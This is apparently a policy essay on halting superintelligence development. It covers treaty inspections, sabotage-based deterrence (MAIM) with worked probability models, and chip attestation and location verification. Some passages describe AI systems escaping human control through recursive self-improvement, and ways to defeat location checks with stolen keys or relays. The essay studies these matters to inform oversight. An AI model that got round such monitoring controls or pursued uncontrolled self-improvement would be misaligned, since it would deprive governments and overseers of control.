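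A country under suspicion could face a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. In a day, the country could not smuggle out thousands of chips, but it could erase records of their use. If the accuser first asks for an explanation, the accused country has another five days to give one. That is fast enough to catch a cluster of 1,000 chips before it finishes, but not one of 10,000.

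More seriously, the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The same rule appears to apply when the council decides whether a member has broken the treaty. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to drop the matter, leave the treaty or act alone. The draft allows a member with credible evidence to act alone, including through sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. In a dispute between the two countries, the treaty could therefore push them towards force sooner than its procedures suggest. Barring the accused country from voting on its own inspection would help, but both governments might then refuse to sign.

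### What is possible with existing hardware

The MIRI treaty needs states to verify rules on what data centres compute. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, judged that states could not yet do this but might be able to after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project and, if they accepted some risk of misuse, agreements to transfer AI chips. They expected detailed rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

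Spying and satellites can show how many chips and power stations a country is building, but they cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues therefore describe a system in which the inspected country proves that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets:

1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix which code and data the data centre used, without disclosing them.
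2. The operator later sends the actual code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, test it against the treaty's rules and release only the result.

One way to produce the commitments is to use existing hardware. Some leading AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the output. States could introduce this quickly for an important share of the world's AI chips, but they would still have to build the neutral data centre, inspect the chips and continuously monitor them for tampering. It is also uncertain whether the chips can resist attack by a powerful government. Harack and colleagues call for more research on this, and Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips may not be secure enough.

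The alternative needs new network equipment that would produce commitments for all the data passing between machines. These devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, so two rivals could make them together in an older factory or test them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy some equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but do not know how much it would cost to install the network devices everywhere. Adding new security features to the chips would take several years. A rival would also struggle to confirm that such a chip contains no hidden functions, because examining its whole structure destroys it.

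Using both systems at once would be best, because they rely on different hardware and a single flaw would be less likely to defeat both. The Oxford conclusions are fairly robust to technical progress, since they already assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of speed, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They are more fragile in that they depend on major governments making a serious effort, and few have begun.

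The MIRI treaty could take effect before any of this is ready, because of its power-off rule. But Scher and colleagues estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away. Until then, most data centres would need inspectors on site or would have to keep their chips off.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The MIRI draft borrows much of its structure from arms control, and the IAEA is its main model for inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to judge whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

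The agency's database of public information is the easiest to copy. Software collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reports as moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish some information about their models but can stop whenever they like.

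Krawec gives full inventories a low rating, mainly because no international body has the power to demand them from AI companies. A nuclear facility has to list all its material, and the agency compares the list with earlier reports and its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. The chip register in the MIRI treaty would work in much the same way. The treaty would also create a body with the power to demand the lists, so the main obstacle is political rather than technical.

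Cameras and seals should carry over well too. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and relies on over 23,000 seals, and similar equipment could show that nobody has removed chips from a site. But it could not show what the chips are doing, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

War on the Rocks explains this difficulty with a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so other countries can count them from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector can only find out which by entering a factory full of commercial secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. AI data centres are as visible as silos but have as many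 uses as fermenters.

Better monitoring can create new problems, because even limited reports can reveal a laboratory's plans. If a data centre reported only its total chip use each week, an analyst could still combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory is preparing a new model. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might learn from data the rival stores today. If the government responds by sharing less, the other side will have more doubt about whether the government is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access.

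The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear inspections a year followed this pattern, since every extra visit was also an opportunity to spy. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. That number is also a political choice and could prove just as contentious. The Oxford design is a promising way to limit spying because inspectors would see only the result of a test. But according to War on the Rocks, no one has proven that evidence of compliance can be separated this cleanly from secrets when a determined state is trying to extract them.

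A treaty against ASI would also have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has so far survived this, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single ASI could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A country that wants to leave their treaty would therefore have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and a country determined to build ASI might ignore the withdrawal rules as well.

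### Political will

Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt the treaty soon. In mid-2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to stop. They also concede that under the treaty the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and inspections could leak secrets. Trump's promise in September 2026 to "only encourage superintelligence" suggests that Washington has not become more receptive to such a treaty.

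MIRI replies that policies often lack political support "right up until" they suddenly have it, and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. Under its proposal, the two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after that, while testing verification methods together. These small early steps are useful even without a treaty, but it is less clear that they lead to one, because a government may welcome warnings about a rival's AI projects without intending to end its own.

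The deeper disagreement is about how much ASI would benefit the country that builds it. War on the Rocks points out that a leading country has little reason to accept even monitoring if it expects its lead to bring lasting dominance. That reason to hold out disappears if nobody could control ASI, as Scher and colleagues and the supporters of national bans argue. The treaty's prospects therefore depend more on whether the two governments come to believe ASI is uncontrollable than on its inspection rules.

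Critics may also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of the most powerful technology in history to ten people or fewer. The comparison is fair only if ASI is likely to arrive soon and someone can control it, yet their main argument for the treaty is that nobody could control it. Their suggestion of narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries answers the worry better.

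### Better algorithms

Even if everyone obeyed the treaty, its limits would become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at this rate, 16 chips could do in about 27 days what takes them two years today, and a single chip could do it in about 14 months. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, and in an emergency its head could lower them immediately, for 30 days at a time. But the lower limits would eventually cover ordinary computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

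Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The institute cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, although the institute calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

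The treaty mainly restricts training and allows people to keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues reasoned that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI much. That assumption already looks weaker, given that OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex in the model's own development. If existing models can help people find better algorithms, inspectors would have to check what users ask the models to do as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect model use to be much harder to verify and to require more invasive controls.

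## Deterrence: threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

The MIRI treaty allows sabotage as a last resort against a country that breaks the rules. A country can also use the threat of sabotage without a treaty, by warning a rival that it will wreck any attempt to build ASI and hoping that the warning is enough. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

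### The threat and its escalation

A government that sees a rival close to ASI has reason to fear that the rival might keep control of the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone, itself included. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the government to disable the project for either reason. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to make an open bid for dominance.

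They describe an escalation in five steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Agents or hackers covertly sabotage the project, for example by degrading a training run.
3. The government launches open cyberattacks on the data centres.
4. It attacks the data centres or their power supply physically.
5. It widens the conflict to targets unrelated to AI.

The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke each kind of attack. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them too heavily. They would also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, first through spying and later through inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues see all this as a way to get through some dangerous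 years until states can agree on something easier to verify.

MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly advice on how to do it more safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the forecast some support. It considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default if governments agree on nothing else, and points out that countries have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology.

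### When a threat is enough

The threat of sabotage will deter a country from building ASI only if the country believes that its rival can detect the project, can stop it, would do so, and has made clear which actions would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds three conditions: the country must be unable to reach ASI without taking one of those actions, it must respond to incentives, and the threatened harm must outweigh what it hopes to gain.

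A small model shows how much this last condition demands. Suppose the builder gains B if the project succeeds and loses C if the rival stops it, which happens with probability p. Holding back gains and loses nothing. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average, so the builder holds back when

p > B/(B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 5, p must exceed two thirds.

To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to strike, and strike successfully. If each step has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which is just enough for the threat to work. In the table below, each row after the first makes one thing harder for the rival.

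| Situation | Notices in time | Decides to strike | Strike works | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Better secrecy | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| Any one of five sites can carry on alone | 90% | 90% | 59% | 48% |
| Six weeks from start to success | 49% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

The 59% is 0.9^5, the chance of disabling all five sites if each attack independently has a 90% chance of success. The 49% uses the rates from the earlier worked example, a 20% chance of detection each week and three weeks to respond, so a six-week project can be detected in time only during its first three weeks. A 13-week project would allow ten weeks, and the chance of detecting it in time would be about 89%. In every row but the first, p is well below two thirds, so the builder goes ahead.

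A larger prize also weakens the threat. If B is 100 instead of 10, p must exceed 95%, and if B is 1,000, it must exceed 99.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The more convincing the builder finds that comparison, the harder it is to deter. A builder that fears losing the race is also harder to deter. Suppose it expects to lose 5 if its rival gets to ASI first, whether it holds back or tries and fails. Its effective gain from success then rises from 10 to 15, and the threshold rises from 67% to 75%.

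A builder that can stop its rival has less to fear from holding back, which is a reason to make the threat mutual. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing partly because deterrence would slow both sides down.

C may also be much smaller than it looks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project the enemy destroys. If so, a builder loses nothing extra by being stopped, C is close to zero, and only certain failure would deter the builder. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), reply that threats are useful even against a builder who goes ahead, because the builder would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less provocative methods. This is a reasonable defence of making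 threats, but it is a much weaker claim than that nobody would try to build ASI.

The rival could instead raise C by threatening things other than the AI project. With B at 100 and p at 73%, C would have to be more than 37 to deter the builder. MIRI calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the country if it tries. Punishment is usually more likely than denial to escalate.

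### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case that rivals could not see enough of each other's progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they cannot photograph a better algorithm, which may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent far less on its R1 model than American companies spent on comparable ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

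Arnold also worries about speed, the number of places to watch and the spying itself. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some across several sites. Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets and get ahead, so it could raise tensions. A country might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

China would be able to see more of American projects than the United States could see of Chinese ones. Security at American laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. China publishes many of its models, which helps outsiders, but usually only once they are finished. The threat of sabotage could therefore restrain an American project more than a Chinese one. This could make the standoff unstable, because *AI Governance to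 Avoid Extinction* says stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough means of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but the objection still counts against MAIM as a solution, because threats of sabotage will not deter a state that knows its rival cannot see its projects.

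### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that sabotage is possible. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take so much time and effort that a company that tried would fall behind its competitors.

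Stopping a project for good is difficult. MIRI points out that developers watch an AI model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier saved copy. In the deterrence model, such an easy recovery might reduce C from 5 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 91%. Attacks on hardware are also likely to be incomplete. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Blocking the chip supply would slow future data centres, but a project could keep running on the chips it already had.

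Mazarr is more sceptical still. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026), he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If a project needs a handful of enormous data centres, a few attacks might delay it for a long time, but Mazarr is probably right if the builder can shift the work to hundreds of smaller sites.

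MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. This slowed both projects, but MIRI's analyst had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. As the analyst admits, the sample is small, and the results depend on what the organisers assumed about sabotage.

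*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, governments could threaten them only with missiles. A government would then have no milder way to show that it was serious.

### Would the other side really strike?

Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the builder got ASI, a strike has a 70% chance of preventing this, and the rival would lose 20 from retaliation and damaged relations if it struck. Striking is worthwhile if the chance that the builder is about to succeed is more than 20 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or about 29%. If the rival would lose 60 by striking, it needs to be about 86% sure. Between two nuclear powers, the loss could be far higher, and the rival might never be sure enough.

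*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims about the most likely case, an American project. The claims are that China would expect ASI to leave it nearly powerless, would be willing to attack the project for that reason, and could make the United States back down. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

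On the first claim, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the lagging country would be so desperate. It might steal the leading model instead of destroying it, and those of its own nuclear weapons that survived a first attack would still protect it. The two countries' AI capabilities are also probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do all the research, and that sole control of ASI might undermine nuclear deterrence. This last point is perhaps the most important disagreement in the debate, and nobody has direct evidence about it.

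Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also expect a gradual competition. There have been signs of greater alarm since then. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But fearing AI-assisted hacking is very different from believing that the United States is about to become invincible, and only that belief would justify risking war.

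Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of the kind of pre-emption they mean. This is good evidence that states will attack a technology project they fear, but weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Drawing the line

MAIM's main red line is full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". Ordinary AI assistance for human researchers would not cross it. The line makes sense because a recursion is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a large one quickly.

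MIRI objects that the line comes too late and is too unclear. Developers hand over research to AI a little at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and each step may look too small to go to war over. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that a response never seems justified. A company could also approach the line unintentionally, because a model that gets better at programming generally gets better at AI research too.

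Researchers disagree about how much time the rival would have. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI treaty, thinks a recursion might lead to ASI within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. In the model above, 13 weeks was enough for deterrence and six weeks was not, so deterrence could depend on a forecast that nobody has been able to test. Mazarr points out that a builder that finished first might be able to block the attack altogether.

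Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line can be vague and still be useful. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, and the uncertainty is about the US response, whereas a government could be unsure whether a forbidden recursion had even happened.

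### The risk of a mistaken attack

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is secretly making a bid for ASI. Its rival's intelligence services raise an alarm 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32, or about 32%.

This is above the 29% threshold at which striking becomes worthwhile, so the rival attacks, and in about two out of three such attacks the project is innocent. If the rival stood to lose 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 3%. A very large prize therefore makes the builder harder to deter and the rival quicker to attack.

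Arnold's AI Frontiers article gives a plausible example of such an error, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States concludes that China is racing to ASI. He also describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared the same thing, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

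Kluth's September 2026 commentary *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the wider AI race to an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match on purpose, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. MAIM relies partly on the same pressure, which works only because the accident might really happen.

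*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* raises the more formal objection that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has such an equilibrium if players may choose at random. But an equilibrium can include occasional cheating and attacks, so its existence would not make MAIM safe.

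The best protection against error is to begin with mild measures. A mistaken attempt to slow a training run does far less harm than a mistaken missile strike, and the accused country has time to explain itself, perhaps through the new US–China channel for AI incidents. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because a developer who mistakes it for a software fault will not learn that it has done something a rival will not tolerate. The risk of anonymous sabotage could still make a project less attractive, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if victims cannot tell who attacked them.

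### Enforcing an agreement, or replacing one

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can lead to agreements. Wary governments will not stop work on a mere promise, they say, but the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections and a way to punish cheating. MIRI finds this argument circular, because a government that uses the threat to win inspections has to say what would trigger an attack, yet without inspections it cannot tell whether the trigger has occurred. It could instead threaten easier targets, such as ordinary data centres, but MIRI notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

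Inspections would make the threat safer. If they cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% in the example above, the chance that an alarm is genuine would rise from 32% to 83%. A government could then wait for better evidence, and an innocent builder would have less reason to fear an attack.

MIRI does not object to force in principle. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But MIRI advises drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see and to attack, and a mistake about timing matters less because ASI would still be far off at that point. However, an earlier line forbids a lot of harmless and useful AI, so a builder has more to lose by respecting it and may doubt that anyone would go to war over it. Such a line is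 easier to defend as part of a treaty both sides have accepted than as one country's demand.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes building the threat of sabotage into a treaty. An international organisation would control computing resources, and both it and every member state would hold significant deterrence capabilities. This would spread the power to enforce the rules, which matters because the United States and China could each block action against themselves under the MIRI draft. But it would also mean that more governments could act on a false alarm.

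*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that countries publicly agree to punish any defector enough to outweigh what it gained. In the model, this would make B negative, and the builder would hold back regardless of the chance of sabotage. But nobody may be able to punish a country that has ASI. Manheim's answer is that the agreement would also include instructions for the future ASI on how to remedy the defection that created it. That could work only if the ASI cared about what people had agreed, which a rushed and secret project would struggle to ensure.

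Other researchers would give up the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, protect its society and data centres against attack, and keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM depends on the ability to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

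This approach would probably reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. It offers less protection against a country that loses control of its own ASI, since other countries would have promised to leave the project alone. It would also make a halt more difficult to enforce, because data centres that a government has hidden, dispersed and fortified against its rivals are harder to inspect, and harder to shut down if that government later breaks a treaty.

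## Chips that prove their identity and location, or need a licence to run

Even if a government hid a data centre, it would struggle to conceal that thousands of registered chips had stopped reporting. Several proposals therefore rely on the chips themselves for evidence. Engineers can already make a chip prove its identity and approximate location. A more ambitious design would make the chip stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, calls for only the mildest of these measures and is meant to catch smugglers rather than halt AI development. But it is close to becoming law, and a halt could use much of the same infrastructure.

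### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. Smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes an indictment in which US prosecutors allege that one group diverted about $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of 2025 and used replica servers to fool inspectors. That sum would buy at most about 16,000 H100s, which would reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours at the speed the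 treaty's drafters assume.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in May 2025. Later versions are looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) made location checks one option among several, alongside on-site audits and certification by an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The approved text would not force chipmakers to build in tracking or remote disabling, and it would let the commerce secretary waive some rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's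 *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026).

The March text also changes what triggers a report. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 told exporters to report credible information that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. Under the March text, Commerce must write a rule requiring a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This is a considerable improvement because a smuggler can disconnect a chip and leave no other evidence. It will also produce false alarms. If one in 1,000 chips fails to respond on a given day for innocent reasons, a fleet of 100,000 will generate 100 reports a day, so the rule has to allow owners some time for repairs.

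Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but makes two good objections. The Act calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would let a cheat prepare for each one. Its deadlines are also long, as Commerce would have a year to require the first mechanisms, two years to assess better ones and up to two more to require those.

The bill is now part of the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text was not yet public, but Eastland's sources expected few changes. In November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher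 China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If passed, the bill would cover only chips sent abroad, so it would not help verify training runs inside the United States.

### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The chip signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A check has five parts:

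1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the public one.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. This fresh challenge prevents anyone from recording an old reply and playing it back.
3. The chip takes fingerprints of its own firmware and settings, and signs them together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the fingerprints with a register of approved values.
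5. If a key has leaked or some firmware turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer revokes the certificate or strikes the firmware off the register, and later checks fail.

Nvidia offers a service that checks chips' identity and firmware daily or on demand. A replica server would fail the check immediately because it has no certified key. But a pass shows only that a genuine chip with approved firmware replied, and that chip could be training a forbidden model at the time.

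Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign replies with an ordinary computer, so a valid reply proves only that the responder has the key. Revoking the key solves this once someone discovers the theft, for example by noticing that two machines are using the same key at once.

Someone trying to cheat can also use a relay, which passes the challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else and sends back the chip's reply. Because the signature is valid, the verifier may wrongly conclude that the chip is in the building under inspection. The verifier can detect the relay by timing the reply.

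### Measuring distance by delay

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server that sent the message. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 ms to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The owner can add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A relay cannot make a distant chip look closer, because the message still has to reach the chip and return.

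The location check works only if nobody steals the chip's key. A thief can put a computer holding the key next to the landmark, and it will reply within a millisecond while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

The test is also better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it has been moved. A reply that takes 30 ms might come from Shenzhen, or from a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection, and the time a chip spends computing its signature also makes it seem farther away. Strictly, the verifier should allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. The 10 ms reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen. It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is around 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out a chip across the border.

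Checking a chip's location also does little to identify who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips that stay in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, addresses this, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to start blocking Chinese firms from renting large clusters. In an international halt, location checks could keep the chip register accurate, but they would still do little to identify the chips' users.

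### What chipmakers have shipped

Nvidia sells the chips that Congress worries about most, and its position has changed considerably. In December 2025 it revealed software that estimates a chip's country from attestation data and network delay, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. It made the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program that reads a chip's condition but cannot change anything. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, saw little value in the software against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

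In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. Nvidia could stop selling chips to a company that refused, but this would not affect the chips the company already had.

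Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is weaker now that Nvidia is imposing a mechanism of this kind on its own customers. Nvidia's software supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the older H100 can also attest to its identity. Intel runs a service that checks H100 attestations, and according to Transformer, engineers have demonstrated location checks on the chip.

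The commercial objection, that buyers would switch to foreign chips, is harder to dismiss. In the Townhall article, a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers marketed satellites with no American parts. Customers could likewise switch to Chinese AI chips, which an American register would not cover. Huawei shipped 572,000 of these within China in the first half of 2026. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States sell more chips to countries it only partly trusts. That seems right for buyers who have no better source, but a ban on all advanced training would give every buyer a much stronger reason to find one.

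Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it certifies the keys, runs the verification service and profits from the sales. US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its chips there. An outside verifier would make such assurances more convincing.

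### The dispute over remote disabling

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the claim. The worry is reasonable whether or not the H20 has a backdoor, because no government would want its research or hospitals to depend on chips that a rival could switch off.

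Nvidia rejects such a switch on principle. Its August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that remote disabling would be "a gift to hackers" and create a single point of failure in machines such as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. The post's main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia does accept monitoring software that customers choose to install. Some customers must now install Fleet Intelligence, so it fits that description less well.

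The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the security objection to location checks. These checks do give hackers another target, since a stolen database would show where a country keeps its chips. But a hacker who broke into a read-only monitor could not use it to turn anything off, so location checks are much less dangerous than a function that can disable chips.

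### Licences that expire

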